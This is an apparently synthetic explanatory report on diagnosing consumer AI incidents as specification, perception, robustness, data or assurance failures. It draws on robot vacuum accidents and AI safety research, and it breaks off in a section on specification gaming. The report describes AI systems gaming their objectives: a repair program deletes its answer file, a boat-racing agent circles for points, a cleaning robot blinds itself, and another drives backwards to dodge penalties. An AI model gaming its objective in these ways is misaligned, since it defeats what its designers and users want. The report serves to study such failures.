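# Telling specification failures apart from perception, robustness and data failures in consumer AI incidents

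## The kinds of failure and the questions that separate them

Consumer AI products are goods and services for the general public that make some of their own decisions, such as robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis, recommendation feeds and chatbots. When one of them hurts somebody, investigators want to know what kind of mistake caused the harm, because that determines the repair. A product with the wrong goal needs a different goal. A product that misread its surroundings needs better sensors or better software to interpret their data, and changing its goal would not help. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies unintended harm from AI systems, have names for the main kinds of mistake. These names are harder to apply to real incidents than to learn, as a small household accident shows.

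On 3 January 2015, a 52-year-old woman was asleep on the floor of her home in Changwon, South Korea, when a robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair. She woke in pain, could not pull free, and called the fire service. According to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), it took two paramedics to get her hair out of the nozzle. She lost some strands but was not seriously injured. The Irish Times' *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner* reported that the machine took in the hair "apparently mistaking it for dust".

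That would be a perception failure. The system misinterprets its surroundings or input, but its action would be reasonable if the interpretation were correct. If the hair had been dust, picking it up would have been right.

But suppose the sensors correctly registered a human head and it made no difference. A system's objective is whatever its makers build or train it to achieve. For a vacuum cleaner, that might be only the amount of dirt collected or floor covered. Both are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people actually want, and neither accounts for injury to people. The accident is then a specification failure, meaning that the objective itself ranks a harmful outcome as good or acceptable, so pursuing it well still does harm. When the harm falls on something the objective omits, as here, researchers call it a side effect.

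But the objective may have included staying clear of people, and the machine may have done so in every home where the maker tested it, all with people who sleep in beds. A head at floor level would then be a new situation, and the accident would be a robustness failure, in which a system works in familiar conditions but fails in unusual or unforeseen ones. The difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. TimesLIVE noted that sitting and sleeping on the floor is common in South Korea, so a machine tested elsewhere could have encountered this shift on its first day there.

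The machine may instead have learned to recognise dirt from examples, each with a label giving the answer the system learns to predict. If hardly any examples showed hair still attached to a person, or if somebody had labelled such pictures as debris, the machine would go wrong during ordinary use in Korean homes. This is a data failure, in which the training examples are too few, unrepresentative or wrongly recorded.

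An assurance failure, in which people could not adequately monitor, stop or correct the system while it ran, can accompany any of the four candidate causes. The vacuum ran for about a minute before it stopped, and even then its owner could not get loose.

The software may also have had little to do with the incident. A short news item, *robot vacuum cleaner attacks woman* (2015), describes a nozzle with a roller inside, and a roller winds in long hair regardless of what the software does. The press coverage is consistent with all of these explanations.

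### Where the categories come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to sort accidents by where the design process went wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts failures into three groups. In the first, the designer has specified the wrong objective, and pursuing it causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that route is quicker, or, if rewarded for seeing no messes, switch off its own vision. In the second, the designer could recognise good behaviour but can't practically check it often. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and set aside a stray phone, but asking staff about every object would defeat the purpose of having a robot. In the third, the objective would produce the right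 behaviour if the system had perfect beliefs, but the data or the model is inadequate. A robot trained in offices may use methods that are dangerous on a factory floor.

The counterfactual test for separating the first group from the third is whether the harm would still have happened if the system had learned better. With unlimited experience, the vase-breaking robot would get faster but still break the vase.

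Two years later Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a simpler division into specification, robustness and assurance. Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, quoted their aim as "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research", so they were sorting research topics and made no claim about accidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, adopted the scheme and defined each part in one line. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance means that human operators can analyse and understand it, and specification means that its behaviour matches the designer's intentions.

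*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a CSET brief for policymakers, then turned the three research areas into three types of accident. Two of its invented but plausible examples are especially useful because the product and the harm stay the same while the cause changes. In both, a power company runs its stations with software that predicts energy prices. In the robustness failure, an engineer at the grid operator accidentally feeds simulated data into a public channel. The software reads the data as a huge oversupply of electricity, shuts down several plants and blacks out the region. A year later, the company is running a new version with a filter for obviously false data. The specification failure happens a few months after that, during a heat wave. The new version drives the turbines past their physical limits in pursuit of high prices because its algorithm doesn't account for wear,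 causing a second regional blackout that the filter could not have prevented.

The three-part scheme of specification, robustness and assurance is less helpful further down the list. Arnold and Toner put three different cases under robustness: a skin-cancer app that misses cancers on dark skin because its developers trained it mainly on data from northern Europe; a driverless taxi that brakes for a singer's face on a bus advertisement; and a chemical plant that vents chlorine after a windstorm damages its sensors. The app needs more training images of dark skin, the taxi needs a way to tell a printed face from a pedestrian, and the plant needs a way to detect failed sensors. An investigator who stops at "robustness" doesn't yet know which of these repairs to order. The scheme has no separate place for data or perception failures, so this report adds a category for each.

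### The same distinctions in symbols

To make the differences easier to check, we use *U*(*a*, *s*) for the value, to the people affected, of the machine doing *a* when the world is in state *s*, and *R*(*a*, *s*) for the score that the specified objective gives the same act. The machine represents the state as *ŝ*, which may not match *s*. The training distribution, *D*, is the range of labeled situations the system learned from. We set the value of doing nothing to zero, so an act is harmful when *U*(*a*, *s*) < 0.

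An ideal system would pick the act with the highest *R* for the state it perceives. A trained system only approximates this, and how closely depends on *D*.

| Failure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Specification | The act that scores highest under *R* in the true state *s* has *U* < 0. Making *ŝ* equal to *s* does not help. |
| Perception | *ŝ* ≠ *s*. The chosen act scores highest for *ŝ* and would have been harmless if *ŝ* were true. The act that scores highest for *s* is harmless. |
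| Robustness | *R* ranks the acts correctly and the system does well on situations typical of *D*, but *s* is unusual and lies outside *D* or at its edge, and there *U* < 0. |
| Data | *R* ranks the acts correctly and *s* is an ordinary case in use, but *D* holds too few such cases or labels them wrongly. Training with the same *R* on a corrected *D* gives *U* ≥ 0. |
| Assurance | *U* < 0, and nobody was able to see this and substitute another act in time. |

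In a laboratory, researchers can write down both *U* and *R*. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, does this for side effects. In one puzzle, a box that the agent can push but not pull blocks its way to a goal. The reward, *R*, concerns only reaching the goal. A separate performance function, representing *U*, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't get it out again. The specification failure is the difference between the reward and the performance score. For a product on sale, the company has a record of *R*, but *U* is mostly unwritten.

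The rows can overlap. The cleaning robot that switches off its vision is a specification failure, though it looks like a perception failure because *ŝ* is a spotless office and *s* is a filthy one. Its designers meant to score *s*, but they based the reward on the messes the robot sees, which are part of *ŝ*. Falsifying *ŝ* therefore became the robot's best option, and a better camera wouldn't fix that. Labels also fit two rows, since they are part of both the data and what the objective rewards. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats Amazon's experimental résumé-screening tool as misspecified because it learned to favour people resembling past hires when the company wanted strong candidates, but one could just as easily call that a data failure.

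### Gaming, and when a proxy is hackable

Specification gaming gets the most attention of any kind of specification failure. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of their examples is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

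That requires a search process. A learning algorithm tries many behaviours, keeps those that score well, and eventually finds one that scores well for the wrong reason. When the objective is a reward, this is called reward hacking.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Call a rule for choosing acts a policy, π, and write *J*<sub>R</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>U</sub>(π) for the total that the policy can expect under the proxy and under the true reward. The pair *R* and *U* is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

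*J*<sub>R</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>R</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>U</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>U</sub>(π′).

In words, there is some change of behaviour that the proxy counts as an improvement and that actually makes things worse.

Their worked example is a household robot with three rooms to clean, the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy scores the rooms 1, 1 and 0. This proxy is incomplete but safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. If the owner asks only for the attic, cleaning it scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. The worse result scores higher, so this proxy is hackable. Whether leaving things out of an objective is harmless depends on how much the missing parts are worth together.

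This definition is so strict that it has limited use in judging incidents. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random with fixed odds, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives the same reward whatever happens. Practically every proxy in a real product is therefore hackable in this sense, and an investigator who showed that a vacuum cleaner had a hackable objective would learn almost nothing about why it caught somebody's hair.

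Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that comes closer to what an investigator needs. They start from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of doing the job, and require that the proxy and the true reward be correlated under it. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. In their traffic example, the true reward is the negative of everybody's commuting time and the base policy is typical human driving, so a controller is reward hacking if commuting takes longer under it than it would with human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. The definition also gives investigators a baseline they can often measure.

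### A correct objective and a wrong goal

Bad behaviour is weaker evidence of a bad objective than it seems. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level, the coin was against the wall at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and competently made its way to the end of the level.

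*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior, and the agent learned to go right. Someone watching only the second set of games would wrongly conclude that the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the wall.

This is goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as a system keeping its capabilities in a new situation but using them towards an unintended goal, even though the training feedback was correct. They class it as a kind of robustness failure. In the notation above, the system behaves as though it were maximising another function *R*′, which matches *R* on *D* but differs from it elsewhere.

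One experiment shows the difference between an agent that pursues the wrong goal and one that loses its skill. The agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its own reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot. The first failure is goal misgeneralization, and the second is incompetence in a new situation, which did much less damage because an agent that does nothing collects no penalties.

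Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives, following Ortega and colleagues, and Rudner and Toner illustrate them with a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind, which here is to move the mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is the formula the robot is given, perhaps with one penalty for slowness and another for coming too near other objects. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. A specification failure is a gap between the ideal and design specifications. In goal misgeneralization, the gap is between the design and revealed specifications. News reports cover only a system's behavior, so readers can't tell from them where the gap is.

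Even specialists can fail to settle which kind of failure occurred. InstructGPT was a language model that OpenAI had tuned with human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. Perhaps the training contained few harmful requests, and the model learned to answer every question informatively when its makers meant only harmless ones. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might well have preferred the shoplifting advice if they had seen it, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had been split.

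The type of fault determines which fix will work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. Better predictions help if the system fails because its predictions are poor, but if the learned scoring is biased, they make it more competent at pursuing the wrong thing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that faults can also occur together, as when an imperfect objective then generalises badly.

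### The questions in order

An investigator can work through five questions. The order matters because an early answer can make the later questions pointless.

1. Did the event happen as told? Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, identified the Changwon machine as a Roomba, the best-known robot vacuum. Its manufacturer, iRobot, then got in touch to say that the machine was not one of its models, and an update to that effect now heads the article. Vision Systems Design's *Sensationalism Sells* (2015), an editorial in a trade magazine, repeated the correction two months later. None of these reports names the real maker. Without a maker there are no design documents to request, and the inquiry into this incident ends here, with four candidate causes still standing. The useful evidence at this stage is the earliest local reporting, the records of whoever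 attended, and the maker's own account, which deserves some caution because the maker has an interest in the answer.

2. Was the system optimising anything? Design documents and technical descriptions usually settle this. A machine that follows a fixed route with its motor running is not searching for high-scoring behaviour, so it cannot be gaming a specification. It can still suffer a specification failure, since a fixed rule is an objective too and may be a bad one. A product that no longer learns after it leaves the factory still counts as optimised if training produced it.

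3. Does the objective score the harmful act well even with perfect information? The investigator needs the objective itself, which may be reward code, the definition of a label, the instructions to human raters or the standing instructions to a chatbot. Feed it the true state. If the harmful act still comes out on top, the specification is at fault. If it doesn't, the next thing to examine is what the system recorded at the time: sensor data, classifications, the text in front of the model. A wrong record points to perception.

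4. Does the system succeed on familiar cases? Test results and error rates from the field answer this, provided somebody has broken them down by type of case. Good results on everyday cases and a failure on a strange one indicate a robustness failure. Poor results on everyday cases suggest the data. The cases have to be familiar to the customers, though, and not just to the developer. Arnold and Toner's skin-cancer app was highly accurate in field tests, because the tests drew on the same northern European population as the training.

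5. Would the same objective with corrected data have avoided the harm? The direct way to find out is to retrain. Shah and colleagues did so with an agent that collected apples in a small grid world while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always about, went on gathering shields at the expense of apples long after the monsters were gone. With the same rewards and games of 100 steps, the problem disappeared. Since only the training situations had changed, the reward cannot have been the cause.

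*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a fuller account of the evidence for AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It calls for activity logs, system documentation with a log of every change, details of the tools the agent used, and enough access to run the incident again. It also divides an agent's errors into four stages: observing, understanding, deciding and executing. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website may overlook a piece of existing code, which is an error of observation, or fail to grasp that a subscription means billing the customer again next month, which is an error of understanding. Both are false beliefs (*ŝ* ≠ *s*). If the assistant had the facts right but still built its own card form when a safer ready-made one existed, the error was in deciding, and the objective or the training may be at fault.

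Logs of this kind can distinguish incidents that look identical from outside. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues of two crashes of the same driverless vehicle with similar injuries, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. The crashes would look the same in a record that listed the harm as a collision and the cause as distribution shift. Some models also write out their reasoning before they act. This can reveal a false assumption or an undesirable plan, but the written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action.

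Most of this evidence belongs to the companies, which keep some of it only briefly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Developers have little incentive to publish what they find, and the public incident databases, which draw largely on news articles, contain none of the logs. Unsurprisingly, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) still call incident analysis "nascent" in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, and accept that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

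### When nobody thought of it

Some of that disagreement would remain even after full disclosure. The most common explanation of an AI accident is that the designers never thought of the situation, which can mean either that they left a term out of the objective or that they left a case out of the training and testing. For example, "Nobody imagined a person asleep on the floor" could fairly describe either omission.

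One way to tell a specification failure from a data failure is to add the missing case and leave the objective unchanged. For example, every test home in Changwon could include a sleeping person. If the objective counts only dirt, and hair registers as dirt, a learning machine will go on collecting hair, perhaps more successfully than before, because the objective has no term for contact with people. If the objective already penalises that contact, the extra practice should teach the machine to steer round people, which would point to a data failure.

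The test doesn't always give a clear answer. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, navigation apps send drivers down side roads that are empty because the neighbourhood has been evacuated ahead of a wildfire, and the fire traps them. Arnold and Toner call this a specification failure because the routing ignores fire safety. That seems right if the objective is to minimise expected travel time, since an empty road is fast. But a trapped driver never arrives, so travel time alone would have ruled out that road if the app had had information about where the fire was heading. On this reading, the objective was adequate, at least for the trapped drivers, and the app lacked information or had never handled an evacuation.

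The boundary also depends on how "specification" is defined. Krakovna and colleagues trace many specification problems to details that "simply never occurred to the designer", and they use the term broadly enough to include the choice of training environment. Under that definition, a case missing from training is also a specification problem, so the distinction between specification and data failures disappears. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, an online essay, argues that the label depends on how one divides responsibility between the reward and the training process. If a narrow, single-purpose system somehow kidnapped someone, most observers would blame the training, because nobody expects to have to tell such a system not to kidnap people. If the system had general abilities, the same omission would start to look like a flaw in the objective.

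This report uses "objective" only for the reward, label, rule or instruction, so that documents can at least show whether the objective included the relevant term. The repair often won't identify the kind of failure, because a maker in a hurry may add a detector and a new rule together, and either could have caused the improvement. The same problem arises with the robot vacuum that spread dog mess through a house in 2016, though in that case the manufacturer is known.

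## The robot vacuum that spread dog mess, 2016

Jesse Newton of Little Rock, Arkansas, had set his Roomba to clean the house at 1:30 every morning. One night in the summer of 2016, some time after midnight, the family's puppy defecated on the living-room rug. The robot started on schedule, drove through the mess and kept going. Newton found out at about 3 a.m., when his four-year-old climbed into bed smelling of dog mess. The robot was standing in the living room, covered in dog mess, "with a glowing green light, like everything's OK", he wrote in a Facebook post, which Mic's *Here's a Viral Facebook Post About a Roomba Spreading Poop* quoted at length.

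The wheels had left trails 25 feet long, and there was mess on the carpets, furniture legs and toy boxes. Newton spent three hours cleaning. The rug could not be saved. The robot stopped working in the bathtub, but the shop replaced the robot under warranty. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Couple Learned The Hard Way*, people shared the post more than 300,000 times.

There is little reason to doubt the story. A spokesman for iRobot, the Roomba's maker, told the Guardian "we see this a lot". Metz, in *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop*, describes a near-identical case from November 2014, in which Chantelle Darby's Roomba ran at night, hit a foster dog's mess and left tracks of it in her office. Later accounts changed only the details. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, put the house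 in Florida, but it was in Little Rock according to the news story they cite.

### What the robot could sense and how it moved

The press coverage doesn't name Newton's model, and iRobot was selling robots with two kinds of navigation at the time. iRobot's *How does my Robot Navigate?* describes the older kind, in the 500 to 800 series, as a "responsive algorithm". When the robot meets an obstacle, it records the location and moves off in another direction, continuing until the battery runs low or it finds no new area to clean. The 900 series, which arrived in September 2015, added a camera that picked out landmarks so that the robot could work out its position and clean systematically. The robot did not keep the map for the next run. Leswing (2015), in *Roomba 980 robot smarter, yet still dumb enough to bash into walls*, described the earlier models as bouncing around the home in a seemingly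 random pattern.

That description was close to the design. Explain that Stuff, a science and technology website, summarises an early iRobot patent that combines "wall following" with "random bounce", in which the robot drives until it hits something and then heads off in a random direction. iRobot's *Roomba 800 Series Owner's Manual* also describes a spiral pattern for concentrated patches of dirt and a sensor that makes the robot clean more intensely where it detects dirt.

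The other sensors helped the robot keep moving and avoid hazards. A bumper registered collisions, wheel encoders showed whether the wheels were slipping or stuck, and drop sensors showed whether a wheel was hanging in the air. Four infrared sensors under the front edge detected stairs. None of these could distinguish dog mess from floor. A soft pile gives way before it pushes in the bumper, and the stair sensors register it as solid ground. The dirt sensor may have made things worse, because if it registered the mess as ordinary dirt, the robot would have gone over it again. Nobody has reported whether that happened.

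So was anything in the machine learned or optimised? In the 800 manual, iRobot wrote that Roomba "calculates the optimal cleaning path", which sounds like it. But the behaviour behind the phrase is a handful of fixed routines with rules for switching between them. Whatever optimising took place, engineers did it before the product went on sale, when they settled on walls and bounces as the best way to cover a room. iRobot doesn't state outright that these models learned nothing. Still, nothing in its account requires learning, and none of the descriptions above mentions a score that the robot tried to raise. On that evidence, this was not specification gaming. (The Roomba that learned to drive backwards was a home-built project, and a different story.)

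### Three candidate causes

The robot's fixed rules amounted to an objective of covering the floor. The best evidence for a specification failure is the green light, because the night had gone well by every measure the robot had. Coverage is usually a good proxy for cleanliness, since vacuuming a floor normally makes it cleaner. But once the wheels were fouled, the robot dirtied every further square metre it covered, and nothing in its rules penalised that. This is an odd side effect because the damage was to the floor, which the robot was meant to clean.

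Even if the robot had detected the mess's exact location, it would have driven through it, because it was programmed to turn away from obstacles and drops and to cover everything else. The argument for a perception failure is that the robot had no way to detect the mess. It registered a clear floor, which is reasonable to drive across.

Dark rugs also cause trouble for these machines, and the diagnosis there is much clearer. HowStuffWorks' *Roomba Navigation* explains that the stair sensors constantly send out infrared signals and rely on their bouncing straight back. A black or boldly patterned rug can absorb so much of the infrared that hardly any returns, so the robot backs away as it would from the top of a staircase. This is a perception failure. The robot detects a drop that isn't there, stopping would be right if the drop were real, and a robot that detected the floor correctly would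 clean the rug under the same rules. Changing the objective to weaken the rule against drops would be a bad fix because the robot would eventually go down the stairs, and taping over the sensors has the same drawback.

The remaining candidate is a robustness failure. The robot had worked night after night (Kelly Newton, Jesse's wife, called it "a lifesaver" for puppy hair and snack crumbs) and failed on the one night when something unusual lay on the rug. Such an event is rare for one family but not for the manufacturer, since iRobot had sold more than 14 million Roombas by late 2015. If ten million of them were running and one in a thousand met a mess each year, there would be 10,000 such incidents a year. Those two inputs are invented, but "we see this a lot" suggests that the true number was not small. Failing to design for such a foreseeable event may well be negligent, but that is a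 legal question. As a diagnosis, robustness has the same weakness as perception. It assumes that the robot's objective ranks the acts correctly in the unusual case, and a rule that only counts coverage does not.

The remaining categories add little. There was no training data to correct. There was an assurance failure of a kind, since everyone was asleep and nobody could press stop. Darby's experience suggests that running the vacuum in daytime doesn't solve the problem. She and her husband bought a second Roomba and ran it during the day, and eventually the same thing happened again, though Metz doesn't say whether anyone was in the room.

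By the strict test, this was a specification failure, but a better objective might not have protected the rug.

### An invented example

In this made-up example, a robot earns one point for each square metre it cleans in a home with 40 m² of floor, where a dog has left a mess covering 0.1 m². The robot scores 40 if it drives over the whole floor, including the mess, and 39.9 if it goes round the mess. An engineer can add a 50-point penalty for smearing, a detector that recognises the mess, or both.

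| Design | What the robot does | Score under its own objective |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no detector | Drives through | 40 |
| Penalty only | Drives through | −10 |
| Detector only | Drives through | 40 |
| Penalty and perfect detector | Goes round | 39.9 |
| Penalty and 95% detector | Goes round 19 times in 20 | 37.4 on average |

With the penalty alone, the robot loses 50 points and behaves as before, because it can't tell a fouled room from a clean one. Its only possible response would be to stay in its dock, which scores 0. If the chance of a mess on any given night is *p*, going out scores 40 − 50*p* on average, so staying in the dock scores higher only when *p* is above 0.8, and few dogs make messes that often.

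With the detector alone, the robot registers the mess and compares 40 with 39.9. It drives through, now fully informed.

Making both changes works because the robot then chooses between scores of −10 and 39.9. With a detector that catches 95% of messes, the expected score is 0.95 × 39.9 + 0.05 × (−10), or about 37.4. Nearly all of the loss comes from the 5% of messes the detector misses. Each extra percentage point of detection raises the expected score by about 0.5, roughly five times what the robot loses by making the detour.

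The counterfactual test works when only one thing is broken, but here the objective was wrong and the sensor was missing. An investigator who tried the repairs one at a time would see each fail, and might conclude that neither the objective nor the sensors were at fault. Until the sensor was added, nobody could have told from the robot's behaviour that the objective was also wrong.

Real detectors also raise false alarms, which the same arithmetic can take into account. Suppose the robot detects something that is dog mess with probability *q* and otherwise a harmless stain. Driving over it is worth 40 − 50*q*, and going round is worth 39.9, so the robot should go round whenever *q* exceeds 0.002, or 1 in 500. With this penalty, it will leave many harmless patches of floor unswept. A manufacturer that wants fewer unswept patches can lower the penalty.

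### The 2021 camera and its limits

iRobot went after the missing sensor. Colin Angle, its co-founder and then chief executive, told Metz in 2021 that the company had been considering detectors for more than five years, including capacitive sensors, which can measure things like pressure, and smell sensors. It settled on a camera once it had become realistic to put enough computing power for image recognition inside the robot. The Roomba j7+ went on sale that September for about $850.

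iRobot needed many pictures of dog mess to train the detector. Staff bought "all the realistic gag poop you can buy on the internet", made models out of Play-Doh, painted them brown, and photographed them in different lighting and from different angles. Employees also photographed their own pets' mess. Metz reports Angle as saying there were hundreds of Play-Doh models. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* quotes him as saying "many, many thousands", from an interview with The Verge. When the j7+ meets an obstacle, it can send a photograph to the owner's phone. Owners can then choose to add the picture to iRobot's training data and, as The Robot Report describes, tell the robot how to treat such objects in future.

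A camera that recognises dog mess is only useful if the robot is also instructed to avoid it, so iRobot changed the objective along with the sensor, as the fix in the invented example also required. The repair also made a data failure possible, which the 2016 machine couldn't have had. A detector that learns from pictures can be trained on the wrong ones, for example pictures of Play-Doh models instead of real dog mess.

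iRobot backed the camera with a promise to replace any j7+ that failed to avoid pet waste. The promise has limits. iRobot's American offer runs for one year from purchase, covers solid cat or dog waste only, and provides a new robot and nothing else. The British and European terms spell out the exclusions: soft waste, vomit, hairballs, other animals, and any damage to carpets and floors. In Australia and New Zealand the owner must report the incident within seven days, and the promise is void if the avoidance feature was never switched on. Under any of these terms Newton would have got a new robot and no new rug, which is what his shop gave him in 2016. The exclusions may also hint at where iRobot trusted its detector less, though a lawyer might have added them anyway. The promise depends on the company too, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy at the end of 2025, which BGR's *The 10 Best Robot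 Vacuum Cleaner Brands According To Consumer Reports* attributes to Chinese competition and tariffs, and not to the quality of the products.

Independent testers have found that the camera works. RTINGS, a product-testing site, puts fake waste on bare floor and on carpet among shoes, socks and cables, and runs each robot three times. Any contact with the waste counts as a failure, and the score comes from the worst run (Lanctot, *Our Robot Vacuum Tests*). The 2025 update of *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021) found that the j7+ consistently identified and avoided the waste. It did slightly worse with obstacles on carpet, and it stayed so far from many of them that it left some floor uncleaned, which is roughly what the sum with *q* would lead us to expect. However, the test waste is fake, as was much of the training material, so a detector that recognises replicas better than real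 waste would still do well in this test.

Other robots do much worse. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* reports results from a laboratory run by CNET, a technology site that rebuilt its testing procedures in late 2025. Each robot faces six obstacles, which are a cord, a sock, a pet toy and three servings of simulated pet waste. One serving is in a corner, and the robot can avoid it only by leaving the corner dirty. Seven of the 24 models avoided nothing, including the 3i S10 Ultra, whose maker advertises "perfect obstacle avoidance". The SwitchBot S20 avoided five of the six obstacles, one of the best results, but still got waste wrapped round a wheel. A recent Roomba, the 205 DustCompactor, picked up 99% of the sand on hardwood, the highest figure of any model, but avoided only one obstacle. iRobot lists a front-facing camera for two of its other current lines but not for the 200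 series. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the models differ in other ways, but it is what one would expect if the j7+ relies on its camera to avoid obstacles.

CNET found that the robots that cleaned best tended to be the worst at avoiding obstacles. Adrian Dunkley, an AI researcher, told the site that this is partly physical, because strong suction and speed leave less time to react, and partly deliberate, because manufacturers relax the avoidance threshold to get more dirt off the floor. Relaxing the threshold amounts to lowering the penalty for hitting an obstacle. If Dunkley is right, some current robots may drive over things that their sensors detected, which would be a specification failure that can't be partly attributed to a missing sensor. Test scores can't identify these robots, because the trail looks the same whether or not the robot detected the waste. A log of what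 the robot detected before contact would distinguish the two cases. The app for the Noesis Florio warns customers of this kind of trade-off, saying that its pet mode, which improves hair removal, "may reduce the robot's obstacle avoidance capability". The sensors are the same in both modes, so the owner is choosing between objectives.

### One heading for unlike causes

Newton's robot also appears in a public catalogue of AI side effects, hosted by Oregon State University, that Saisubramanian and colleagues set up to give researchers common test cases. Entries typically give the task, the type of product, the harm, whether the machine finished its job, the place and the date, but they have no field for the cause. Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose a scheme for describing side effects by properties such as how severe, reversible, frequent and avoidable they are, but it doesn't include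 the cause either.

The entries belong together under their definition of a negative side effect, which is any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended one. They state explicitly that such an effect can occur when the objective is fine and the system merely lacks knowledge. A reader who takes "side effect" in the narrower sense, as harm to something the objective leaves out, may wrongly assume that every entry is a case of a badly chosen objective.

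The seagull incident shows how much causes can differ. In Boston in 2018, self-driving cars on test stopped for gulls that stood in the street and would not move, and a driver had to take over to startle them. The cars had detected the birds correctly, and every passenger would want a rule against collisions. But the software didn't account for gulls getting out of the way when a car creeps towards them. The developers solved the problem by programming the cars to edge forward. A better camera would not have helped, and with a smaller penalty for collisions the cars might have killed some gulls. The closest category is a robustness failure, since stopping works well enough for birds that fly off. The incident is barely a side effect, because it disrupted the journey itself.

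Other entries involve different kinds of failure. Amazon's Alexa ordered dollhouses for people when it picked up the words "Can you get me a dollhouse" from their televisions. This was a perception failure, because the order would have been right if the owner had spoken. A Roomba chipped the paint off the bottoms of doors. It was working normally, since it locates obstacles by hitting them, and no rule penalized damage to paint.

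The catalogue also lists the Korean woman's case as a robot "mistaking her hair for dust", but that explanation was only a newspaper's guess. The entry calls the machine a Roomba, although the catalogue has entries as late as November 2020, more than five years after iRobot's correction.

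## Popular stories told as specification gaming

Victoria Krakovna's public collection is better known than the Oregon catalogue and also groups together failures with different causes. Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, merged several scattered lists of odd AI behaviour into one spreadsheet in 2018. In her covering post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she asked readers to send in more examples. She also warned that specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose, is a "somewhat vague" category. Her rule for inclusion was that the behaviour should clearly be a hack and not just a poor solution.

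The easiest way to apply the rule is to look at the score. A robot that walks badly because it trained too briefly has a low score, which more training would raise. A hack already earns a high score, sometimes higher than the intended behaviour could, so more training only makes the hack more reliable.

An undated copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has about 60 entries, each with a short description, the original source and usually a credit for whoever passed the story on. Most of the original sources are research papers, and about a dozen entries came through a 2018 collection of anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues gathered from people who work on simulated evolution. Other entries cite a YouTube video, a bug report, a comment on the discussion site Hacker News or a tweet, and four credit an anonymous submission. One entry includes a caveat that a key an agent made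 reappear in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* may be an intended feature rather than a bug. Readers can therefore judge the source for each story, but the sheet has no column for rival explanations, and anyone who copies only the description loses the sourcing.

The best entries are clear examples of specification gaming. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and the agent went in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI, which chose the reward, published the result with a video. GenProg, a program that repairs other software by evolutionary search, had to make a broken program's output match a file of correct answers. It deleted the file and had the program output nothing. In both cases the objective is on record, the system was plainly optimising it, and the bad behaviour would score well even if the system had perfect information.

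### Entries that fit less well

A hobbyist who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba, rewarded it for speed and penalized it for pressing the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back.

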